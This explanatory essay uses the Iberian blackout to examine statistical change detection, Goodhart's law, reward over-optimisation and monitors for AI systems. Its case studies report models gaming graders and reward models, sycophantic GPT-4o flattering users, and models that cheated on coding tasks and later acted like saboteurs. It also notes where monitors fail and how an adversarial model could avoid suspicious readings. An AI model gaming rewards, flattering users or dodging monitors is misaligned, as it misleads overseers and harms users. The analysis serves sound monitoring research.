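Many of the plants should have stayed connected. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid to run at up to 435 kV, and Bialek notes that transmission voltage stayed below that limit until 12:33:18, when plants had already been tripping for some time. The panel found that some owners had set their overvoltage protection below the required limits. Others had left out the delay that would have let a brief spike pass, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Digital Substation reports that at least ten trips broke the applicable requirements and that some relays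 took readings somewhere other than the plant's grid connection point. The panel could not establish the cause of most trips in the last group, so it is unclear how far correct settings would have limited the cascade.

Even correct settings would have left little room for error. The normal upper limit elsewhere in Europe is 420 kV, but Spain's grid could run at 435 kV, and some plants had to remain connected only up to that same level. The thresholds were badly coordinated as well as badly set. Each plant's protection covered only its own equipment, and every trip raised the voltage at the plants that remained.

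The high voltage in Spain did not count as a violation under the European scale for classifying grid incidents. Voltage exceeded 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the panel's report in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), but the scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds. That delay is a sensible way to ignore brief disturbances, but it was too long to catch this one.

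### The wrong remedy for the reading

As generation disappeared, the frequency fell and load shedding started automatically in both countries. The relays had measured a real shortage of generation, and disconnecting customers is normally the right response to one. In this case it also lightened the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, which pushed the voltage up further. Bialek reports that blocking the load shedding would not have saved the grid either.

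Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said that its defence systems had activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this kind. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the panel also found that load shedding had met its requirements. The panel criticised the design of the defence plans, which it found were "not sufficiently equipped to prevent a fast, overvoltage-induced cascading collapse" (quoted in Power Magazine).

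The usual shutdown methods would not have helped. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, notes that disconnecting customers or power plants tends to make an overvoltage worse. The grid needed equipment to absorb reactive power. Spain had large coils called shunt reactors that could do this, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to switch on the rest by hand and did not have time.

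About half of France's reactors can switch automatically. EPRI describes a similar system in Sweden, where 35 devices switched in quick succession during a seven-second fault in 2022 and helped prevent a collapse. A computer could have used a fixed rule to detect the rising voltage in Spain, but Spain had not connected its voltage readings to the equipment that could lower the voltage. The panel has since recommended automatic control of the reactors, checks on every plant's protection settings, and defence plans that respond to fast changes in voltage.

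Grid signals are easy to interpret largely because engineers have spent decades matching them to known faults. They chose quantities that those faults change sharply, set delays to let harmless disturbances pass, and coordinated the relays so that the one nearest the fault acts first. Each setting also depends on an assumption about what the reading means. Engineers had assumed that low impedance meant a short circuit, but in 2003 overloads also produced it. They had also assumed that low frequency called for shedding load, which was the wrong response during the overvoltage of 2025.

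The overvoltage was unfamiliar to the people who wrote the defence plans, but EPRI found that high voltage had repeatedly disconnected Spanish plants and customers in earlier years. It suggested that operators can become used to such warnings when nothing serious follows. In April 2026, Balkan Green Energy News reported that another ENTSO-E panel had also traced a blackout in North Macedonia to overvoltage.

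## How fast can a change be detected without constant false alarms?

A relay needs very few readings to detect a short circuit, because the current rises so much. Smaller changes are harder to tell from ordinary fluctuation. Suppose one chatbot answer in 10,000 is harmful and the rate doubles. A batch of 1,000 answers will most likely contain no harmful ones, whether it is taken before or after the change.

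Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. Observations arrive one at a time, and at some unknown moment their distribution changes, so some values become more common and others less. After each observation, a rule either raises an alarm or waits for the next one. Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but lengthens the detection delay.

### Adding up weak evidence

The charts that factories used from the 1920s and 1930s mostly flagged single readings outside set limits. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from many readings instead. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, a survey of the field, give Page's cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, in this form:

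W_n = max(0, W_{n−1} + Z_n), with an alarm when W_n reaches a threshold h

Z_n is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the latest observation's probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one. It is positive when the observation fits the new distribution better. W_n is the running total of these values, which starts at zero and never goes below it. Without that floor, a long normal period would push the total far below zero and hide a later change.

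For example, suppose readings follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the fault raises the average to 1. Z_n is then the reading minus 0.5. The threshold in this run is 4, and the fault begins after the fifth reading.

| Reading | Value | Value minus 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
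| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 4.6 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the fifth reading after the change. No single reading is remarkable, since about one in 56 would be 2.1 or higher even without a fault. With these settings, the rule gives a false alarm about every 340 readings and takes about eight readings, on average, to detect the fault. A rule that applied a threshold to each reading separately would need one of about 2.75 to keep false alarms as rare, and would take about 25 readings to detect the fault.

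Page's rule counts observations rather than seconds, which matters for AI agents because the time between their steps varies widely. Modgil (2026, *Bistable by Construction*) replayed records of 20 coding tasks through two simple error monitors. One was a cumulative sum that subtracted 0.10 at each step, added 1 for an error and raised an alarm at 1.0. Its alarms were identical however much time passed between steps. The other monitor's score faded with a half-life of 150 seconds. Its alarm was nearly constant when there was almost no time between steps, and never went off when steps were a minute or more apart.

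### Lorden's limit

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out how fast such a rule can possibly be. Let γ be the average number of observations before a false alarm when nothing has changed. Lorden judged each rule by its average delay in the worst case, in which the change comes at the least favourable moment and after the least favourable readings. When γ is large, the shortest delay any rule can achieve is roughly

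delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new distribution differs from the old. It equals the average value of Z_n after the change, which is the average evidence each new observation adds. A threshold of ln(γ) is enough to keep false alarms at least γ observations apart on average. After the change, the total grows by D per observation on average, so it takes about ln(γ)/D observations to reach that threshold. Lorden proved that Page's rule achieves this limit as γ grows. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, George Moustakides proved in 1986 that with the right threshold the rule is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for every γ.

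The delay grows with the logarithm of γ, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3/D observations. The size of the change affects the delay far more. When the average of a bell curve shifts by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2, so halving the shift makes the delay four times as long.

If γ is one million, its natural logarithm is 13.8. A shift of 5 standard deviations then gives a D of 12.5 and a delay of about one observation. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations gives a D of 0.00125 and a delay of about 11,000 observations.

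For a harm rate that rises from p₀ to p₁, the divergence is

D = p₁ ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))

A rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000 gives a D of 0.0000386. Suppose the operator accepts one false alarm in about 1,000 days. If reviewers grade 1,000 answers a day, γ is one million and the formula gives a delay of about 358,000 answers, or nearly a year. If an automatic grader checks one million answers a day, γ is one billion and the delay is about 536,000 answers, or about 13 hours.

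These figures are too pessimistic for the smaller changes. Lorden's formula describes what happens when γ grows while the change stays the same size, and it overstates the delay when D is very small. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, studied changes that shrink as γ grows. They proved that a more precise approximation becomes exact in that case under certain conditions. It first finds the threshold h from

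e^h − h − 1 = γD′

where D′ is the divergence with the old and new distributions swapped. The delay is then

delay ≈ (h − 1 + e^−h) / D

The table compares the two results. The last column uses the more precise approximation except in the first row, where the shift is too large for it.

| Change | γ | Lorden's formula | Better estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shifts by 5 standard deviations | 1 million | 1 observation | 1 or 2 observations |
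| Average shifts by 0.05 standard deviations | 1 million | 11,000 observations | 4,900 observations |
| Harm rate doubles, 1,000 answers graded a day | 1 million | About a year | 67 days |
| Harm rate doubles, 1 million answers graded a day | 1 billion | 13 hours | 6 hours |

The better estimate also shows that monitoring stops being useful when γD′ is well below 1. The delay then approaches γ, so the alarm comes hardly any sooner than a false one would. With 1,000 graded answers a day and a false alarm every 1,000 days, a 5% rise in the harm rate would take about two years to detect.

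The harm done before an alarm depends on how many answers users receive, including ungraded ones. A service that gives one million answers a day and grades them all would produce about 24 extra harmful answers in the six hours before the alarm. If it graded only 1,000 a day, the alarm would take 67 days, and the service would produce about 6,700 extra harmful answers in that time.

### Late and unreliable grades

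These delays assume that each grade is correct and arrives immediately. If human reviewers take two weeks to grade an answer, the six-hour delay becomes two weeks and six hours. At one million answers a day, about 1,400 extra harmful answers would go out during those two weeks. Some grades take even longer, because the harm from bad medical or financial advice may not show for months.

Automatic grading is faster but less reliable. Suppose the grader flags 90% of harmful answers and, by mistake, 1% of harmless ones. Mistaken flags then far outnumber harmful answers, so doubling the harm rate raises the share of flagged answers only from 1.009% to 1.018%. D falls to about a hundredth of its earlier value. The detection delay grows from 6 hours to nearly 13 days at one million answers a day, and from 67 days to about 600 days at 1,000 answers a day.

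Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested monitors that must rely on approximate grades while a model is still producing its output. With a grader trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly all of one set of harmful outputs. With Llama Guard, a ready-made safety classifier, their detection rate levelled off below 80% on conversations in which people had deliberately tried to provoke harmful replies. Schirmer and colleagues concluded that the quality of the signal limits how well a monitor can perform.

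*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) compared real detectors with Lorden's limit. The detectors had to notice when a language model began to state things that its source documents did not support. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), the theoretical limit on the delay was about 1.3 tokens, given the measurements available to the detectors. Two versions of the main detector took 11.5 and 13.4 tokens on average, but they caught only 24% and 30% of the cases. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the answer, the average delay for detectors of this kind rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

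Even that performance came with frequent false alarms, because the answers were only about 120 tokens long. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detector's score, which captured less than a quarter of the evidence in the measurements. The limit itself was probably too optimistic, because it assumes that every token adds new evidence. Some measurements covered several tokens at once, so they partly repeated the same information.

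### Drifting baselines and gradual changes

Page's rule also requires a description of the signal's normal behavior. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, notes that most research sets the false-alarm rate for a known baseline. A rule can instead allow for a range of possible baselines, but *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) says such a rule can be expected to perform worse than one designed for the correct distributions.

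The baseline of a deployed AI system rarely stays constant. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should use change detection to monitor these systems, but notes that their users, prompts, source documents and software all change over time. Answers within a conversation also depend on what came before, which breaks the assumption that observations are independent.

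Any of these changes, or a small change in the grader, can set off an alarm when the system has no fault. If the grader in the earlier example began to flag 1.01% of harmless answers instead of 1%, the share of all answers flagged would rise slightly more than it does when the harm rate doubles. An operator could update the baseline regularly, but a slow deterioration would then count as normal. Comparison with a control group can separate some of these changes from a real fault.

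Lorden's formula also assumes that the change happens all at once. A cumulative sum designed to detect a doubling of the harm rate tends to fall back towards zero until the rate has risen by about 44%. If the rate climbs steadily and takes 100 days to double, it will have risen that much by day 44. A chance cluster of harmful answers will usually set off the alarm somewhat earlier, but detection still takes weeks, compared with six hours for a sudden doubling at one million graded answers a day.

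Both problems appear in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tried to detect declining performance during long conversations. The decline began with the first turn, so there was no healthy period from which to learn a baseline. The researchers developed their alarm rules on one model, GPT-4o-mini, and applied them unchanged to two others. The cumulative-sum rule detected 6 of 18 declining conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but gave false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 stable conversations, respectively.

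### Why most alarms about rare events are false

An operator might prefer to halt the system as soon as a monitor flags one harmful answer, without waiting for evidence to build up. When harm is rare, however, even an accurate monitor will mostly flag harmless answers. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is harmful and that the monitor flags 99% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged answer is harmful is

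(0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

Out of one million answers, the monitor would flag 99 of the 100 harmful ones, but also 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 100 would be real. At one million answers a day, the monitor would raise an alarm about every nine seconds. For most alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag fewer than about one in 10,000 harmless answers.

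Overall accuracy hides this problem. The monitor in the example is right 99% of the time, but one that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) found the same with language models that get stuck repeating themselves. Only a few percent of responses failed this way, so a monitor that never raised an alarm was highly accurate. A rule that looked only at a response's length scored almost perfectly on AUROC, a standard measure of how well a monitor separates failures from healthy responses. But the rule was useless as a warning because it raised the alarm only when the response had reached its maximum length.

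De Negri and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the internal activity of three models, and measured when each alarm came. They set the thresholds so that about 5% of healthy responses would cause a false alarm. On two of the models, the probes typically gave their first alarm 137 to 232 tokens before the model began repeating itself. On the third, the first alarm typically came after the repetition had started. Probes can therefore warn of some failures in advance. But since only a few percent of responses failed, false alarms at this setting would probably be at least as common as real ones.

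Combining evidence from many answers, as Page's rule does, makes false alarms much rarer, but most alarms can still be false if real changes are even rarer. If a serious change happens once in ten years and a false alarm comes every 1,000 days, each real change will be accompanied by between three and four false alarms on average.

### When more data cannot help

Noisy grades and small changes reduce the evidence in each observation, but an operator can partly make up for this by grading more answers. Grading more answers does not help if the quantity being watched has the same distribution before and after the change, because each observation then adds no evidence. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) notes that D is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

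This would happen with a grader that flagged harmful and harmless answers equally often, because the harm rate could rise a hundredfold without changing the share of flagged answers. A proxy can also look unchanged, or even improve, while the target gets worse. A breaker that monitored only such a proxy would trip after γ observations on average, the same as if nothing had gone wrong.

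## Why does a failing proxy look like success?

Statistical detectors can find small changes in a measure, but somebody first has to know which direction means trouble. When a proxy fails, its reading usually goes up. It would also go up if the system were getting better at its job, so the people watching it have no reason to stop the system.

### How optimisation finds the errors

Suppose a program grades a chatbot's answers from 0 to 100. It grades almost all of them correctly, but it gives full marks to one kind of useless answer, which the chatbot writes once in 1,000 attempts. If the developers show users the first answer the chatbot writes, the flaw hardly matters. They may instead generate several answers and show the one with the highest grade, a method called best-of-n sampling. If no other kind of answer gets full marks, users will see the useless kind whenever it is among the answers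 generated.

| Answers generated | Chance that a useless answer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

The average grade rises all the way down the table. At first users benefit too, because the best of ten honest answers is usually better than the first one. Further down, most of the chosen answers are useless, but the grade keeps rising because the method picks the highest-scoring answer whether or not it deserves its score.

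Training has the same effect. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely, which can make a rare error common. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds that strong optimisation pushes a model towards unusual answers. A grader that learned from examples has seen few of these, so it makes more mistakes on them.

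The same thing can happen when developers change only a model's instructions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which one revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge tended to approve. The system's actual job was to identify defects, and its precision at this did not change.

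### The four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. All four look like progress on a dashboard that shows only the proxy. To tell them apart, researchers need a clean reward, a more trustworthy score that they keep out of training. The table uses the length of a chatbot's answers as the proxy for their quality.

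| Variant | What goes wrong | Clean reward as the proxy rises |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Longer answers tend to be better, but some are long by chance | Rises more slowly |
| Extremal | Extra length helps up to a page, and the model writes ten | Rises, then stalls or falls |
| Causal | Informative answers run long, but padding adds no information | Stays level |
| Adversarial | The model tampers with the word counter | No longer depends on the proxy, and may fall |

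The regressional variant, in which the proxy is the target plus random noise, is usually the mildest. It can become much worse when very large errors are far more common than a bell curve allows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors have a power-law tail thicker than the target's, the two become negatively correlated among the top scores, so choosing the highest scorers means choosing those with the largest errors.

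*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the extremal variant as harder to anticipate, because the system's behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger. A developer who tests only under mild optimisation will find that the proxy and the target agree. The adversarial variant could be harder still to spot on a dashboard, since someone who knows which readings look suspicious can avoid producing them.

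### The over-optimisation curve

Developers often train chatbots against a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Tracking the chatbot's real quality throughout training would take many new human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large reward model in place of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. The large model's score was the clean reward, and the smaller models were the proxies.

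The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. They measured how far the model had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its answers and those of the starting model. The clean reward R, counted from zero at the start, followed two formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

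reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Larger reward models had a smaller β. The proxy's own score kept rising, eventually roughly linearly with d. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 candidate answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The peak of the best-of-n curve follows from a little calculus. Multiplied out, the formula is R = αd − βd², which has a slope of α − 2βd. The slope reaches zero at

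d = α / 2β

where the clean reward is α²/4β. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone.

For example, if α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the clean reward peaks at 0.8, when d = 0.8 / 0.4 = 2. Gao and colleagues used a formula for best-of-n sampling in which the divergence is at most about ln n − (n − 1)/n, so each value of d corresponds to a number of candidates. The table assumes that the proxy gains one point for each unit of d.

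| d | Candidates (n) | Proxy | Clean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 147 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | About 22,000 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | About 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

Users get equally good answers at d = 1 and d = 3, even though the proxy triples between them. The proxy column doesn't show where answer quality peaks.

Under reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), which is much more sensitive to the two constants. Raising α/β by 10%, from 3 to 3.3, moves the clean reward's peak from a d of 7.4 to about 10, an increase of about 35%. The same change would move the best-of-n peak by only 10%.

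Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to the extremal variant. They thought their models were too weak to produce the adversarial variant, and warned that the formulas might stop holding once models could manipulate the proxy.

### What later experiments found

Some newer training methods adjust a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. These methods have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also describes their over-optimisation, with GPT-4's judgements used as the clean reward.

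The clean reward can also follow paths other than a rise and then a fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for best-of-n sampling and similar methods, the clean reward changes direction at most once under certain conditions. It can therefore follow four paths: rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. It can rise steadily even when the proxy is imperfect. Wahi points out that a grader that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing by its scores does no harm. Because the clean reward can also fall before it rises, a breaker that halts at the first drop would sometimes stop a system that was about to improve.

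Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the familiar rise and fall in a newer kind of training, in which an AI judge checks each answer against a written list of criteria. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another company graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 it had dropped to about 28%, while the training judge's score had climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 percentage points from its peak.

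The stronger judge also makes mistakes, so the size of the gap is weak evidence. But if that judge were simply too harsh by a constant amount, its score would not fall while the other score rises. Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by randomly leaving out 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step, which made it harder for the model to rely on any one shortcut. The score on the science questions still fell by 16 to 18 points.

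### Stopping at the peak

In all these experiments, researchers found the peak by looking at the clean reward. The constants α and β come from fitting a curve to clean scores, so a developer who has only the proxy cannot calculate them. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm finds the best number of candidates, but it too needs true scores for a sample of answers.

Clean scores are expensive to get. Yang and colleagues report that they used their stronger judge only for periodic checks because it cost 20 times as much as the training judge. Such checks could still trigger a halt, and some monitors look for the onset of reward hacking during training in a related way. The signal's quality would then depend on the second judge, and its frequency on how often someone pays for a check.

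Regularly repairing the proxy also requires many new labels. Under simplifying assumptions that they did not test, Gao and colleagues calculated that collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model k times at equal intervals adds βd ln k to the final clean reward. With a β of 0.2 and a d of 5, four rounds add about 1.4. Doubling that gain takes 16 rounds in total, each with new labels.

### Can a cap on distance replace the clean reward?

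Developers can estimate d without judging the quality of any answer, by comparing the probabilities that the old and new models assign to the same text. A program could then halt training when d reached a set value, and some evidence suggests that such a cap could work. When Gao and colleagues optimised two language models of different sizes against the same proxy, the clean reward peaked at almost the same value of d. Adding a penalty on divergence to the training reward had much the same effect on the clean reward as stopping early. A developer could therefore use clean scores once to find the value of d at the peak, then reuse that value as the cap in similar runs.

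Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how such a cap should depend on the amount of data behind the reward model. In their mathematical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the permitted divergence, or d². Raising K much beyond ln M brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by no more than about 2.3. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, supported the predicted dependence on M. The formula gives only a rough scale for the cap, though, and the researchers still used clean scores to find the actual peaks.

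The main weakness of a cap is that distance from the starting model does not measure harm. Pump speed in a reactor has a similar limitation, since it indicates coolant flow only while the pipes are clear. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for similar results, so a cap that suits one method would not suit the other. They also noted that some changes to a model increase divergence without affecting either reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour. Wahi similarly points out that if the starting model already produces an exploit occasionally, training can make it common without moving the model far.

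In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) produced such an exploit by training an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarding it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%. The model had mostly stopped giving answers, though before this training it had only occasionally failed to give one. Its responses grew until they reached the length limit, which cut off the final line, where the answer belonged. A penalty on divergence during training did not prevent the collapse. The proxy did not measure whether a response was correct or complete, so the model lost no reward by leaving out the answer.

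In some tasks, no penalty for departing from safe behaviour can separate a hack from real improvement. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three agents in each of four simple grid games. One kept to safe starting behaviour, one had learned to exploit the score, and one had learned from the true reward. The researchers looked for any penalty on distance from the safe agent that would rank the third agent highest. They tried four versions of the test, with ten runs of each. In Rocks and Diamonds, no penalty worked in any run. In Absent Supervisor, a penalty worked in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the version. If a hack scores higher than honest play and is no farther from the safe agent, any penalty strong enough to rule out the hack also rules out honest play.

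A model can also raise its average reward greatly, while barely diverging from the starting model, by giving a tiny probability to an answer whose score is mistakenly enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when scoring errors are heavy-tailed, some models can reach any proxy reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they examined did not appear to have such errors, but they warned that future sources of reward might.

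A cap on d is therefore a reasonable way to limit optimisation against a proxy that developers have already tested with clean scores, but it does not reliably warn them of flaws that nobody has found yet.

### The Bing bug that raised revenue

Websites produce the same kind of misleading success without any AI training. Companies often test changes with an A/B test, which compares randomly chosen users who get the new version with users who keep the old one. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test on Microsoft's Bing search engine in which a bug showed people very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%.

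People searched again because the first results had not helped them, and they clicked on more ads because the ads had become relatively more useful. Both increases counted toward goals Bing's executives had set, which were a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. By those measures the bug was a great success. Kohavi and colleagues remark that if short-term readings matched the long-term goals, Bing would deliberately make its results worse.

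To find a better measure, they split the number of queries in a month into three parts:

queries = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session is a burst of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experimenters decide how many users are in a test, so that number is not evidence of how well the search engine works. Queries per session may rise because people are struggling or fall because they have given up. Sessions per user is the most useful of the three measures, because satisfied people come back more often. Kohavi and colleagues made it a key part of how Bing judges experiments.

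Sessions per user is a slow signal, however, because people need time to decide whether to return. Running a test longer makes most measures more precise, but Kohavi and colleagues found that this did not hold for sessions per user, because the differences between people grew as the weeks passed. Getting a more precise result required including more users each day, which exposed more of them to any bug. The damage can also outlast the test. Three months after another bug gave some Bing users a very bad experience, their behaviour had still not fully recovered.

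### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two accounts of what happened, describes the evidence the company had before the release.

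| Signal before release | Reading | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on prepared questions | Generally good | Supported release |
| A/B tests with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Supported release |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Overruled |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the release process | None |

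OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its expert testers did not explicitly flag it. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company chose to rely on the good numbers over a few people's impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B tests were less independent of training than they appeared. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B tests also counted such ratings, so they were likely to favour the same answers. OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

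The release was complete on Friday, April 25. OpenAI's staff spent the next two days watching early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neither account mentions an automatic alarm or a threshold. Staff identified the problem themselves about three days after the release began, in a product with 500 million weekly users.

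OpenAI then changed its release rules. Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can now block a launch, even when the evidence is a rough measurement or a tester's impression and the A/B tests look good. The company also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Most of these changes give people more power to stop a release on their own judgement. The sycophancy evaluations most clearly provide a new number that could trigger a breaker.

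### Does some other measure always move?

A supporter of automatic halts could object that a failure rarely improves every measure at once, so a breaker should also watch measures other than the proxy. Sahoo and Shenk's legal model fits this argument, because the share of its responses that gave an answer in the required format fell from 90% to 11%, and a simple program could have measured that share.

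The objection also holds up fairly well for Bing. Sessions per user would probably have fallen eventually, and the jump in revenue was itself suspicious. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a later book by Kohavi, Tang and Xu with the same title as the 2012 paper, describes an alert at Bing for experiments that earn too much. The alert usually indicates a serious bug, such as double-counted revenue. In 2012 it went off within hours after a test of longer ad headlines began. That was a false alarm, because the headlines really did raise revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. An alert that responds to a 12% gain would presumably have caught a bug that added more than 30%.

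This alert works because Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, and real gains of that size appear only once every few years. A needless halt also does little harm when it only pauses a test. The same rule is harder for AI developers to use, because they train a model to raise its score and expect large gains when training goes well.

Watching more measures produces more false alarms. If a dashboard has 100 independent measures and each has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold when nothing is wrong, at least one will do so 99.4% of the time. To bring that overall chance back to about 5%, the thresholds must be nearly twice as far from normal, so smaller failures go undetected. False alarms can also have causes other than chance. In one Bing experiment, measures unrelated to the change being tested moved sharply, and many of the effects disappeared when Kohavi and colleagues reran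 it. They traced the problem to users who were still reacting to an earlier experiment.

The objection is weakest for GPT-4o. The known warning before release was the unease of expert testers, which no program could have compared with a threshold. A sycophancy score would probably have changed, but OpenAI had not included one in its release checks, even though its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI now has a reason to track that score, which will help with the next sycophantic model but not necessarily with one that pleases users in some other harmful way.

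## Can a monitor catch reward hacking as it starts in training?

Training is the best setting for an automatic halt. Developers can pause a run and resume it from a saved copy of the model, so a false alarm mainly wastes computing time, and no users depend on the half-trained model. The training program can also log every output with its score. Even a small run may produce 100,000 outputs, and a monitor could check all of them.

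Stopping training early may also prevent wider harm. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang et al.) describes models that learned to cheat on coding tasks in training, then later cooperated with malicious goals and took actions resembling sabotage.

### Deciding when hacking has started

To test a monitor, researchers first need to know when the hacking began. A different group, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built training runs in which they could measure this. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, using an AI judge that scored its answers against written criteria. A second judge added a bonus whenever an answer contained a chosen feature unrelated to quality, such as praise for itself. The score used in training was

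proxy reward = clean reward + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. Because the researchers had added the flaw themselves, they could track the clean reward separately throughout the run.

Their rule for the onset uses the average gap between the proxy and the clean reward, and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the shortcut. The onset is the first step at which both, smoothed over five steps, reach their thresholds. The researchers tried gap thresholds of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with share thresholds of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They took the most common onset across the 12 combinations as the reference, and the earliest and latest as its range.

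The bonus is worth half a point, so a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth of all answers already earn it. The onset therefore marks when hacking has become established, some time after the first hack.

The experiments covered four kinds of shortcut on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. Reward hacking developed in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the model may have produced the feature that earned the bonus too rarely for training to reinforce it in time.

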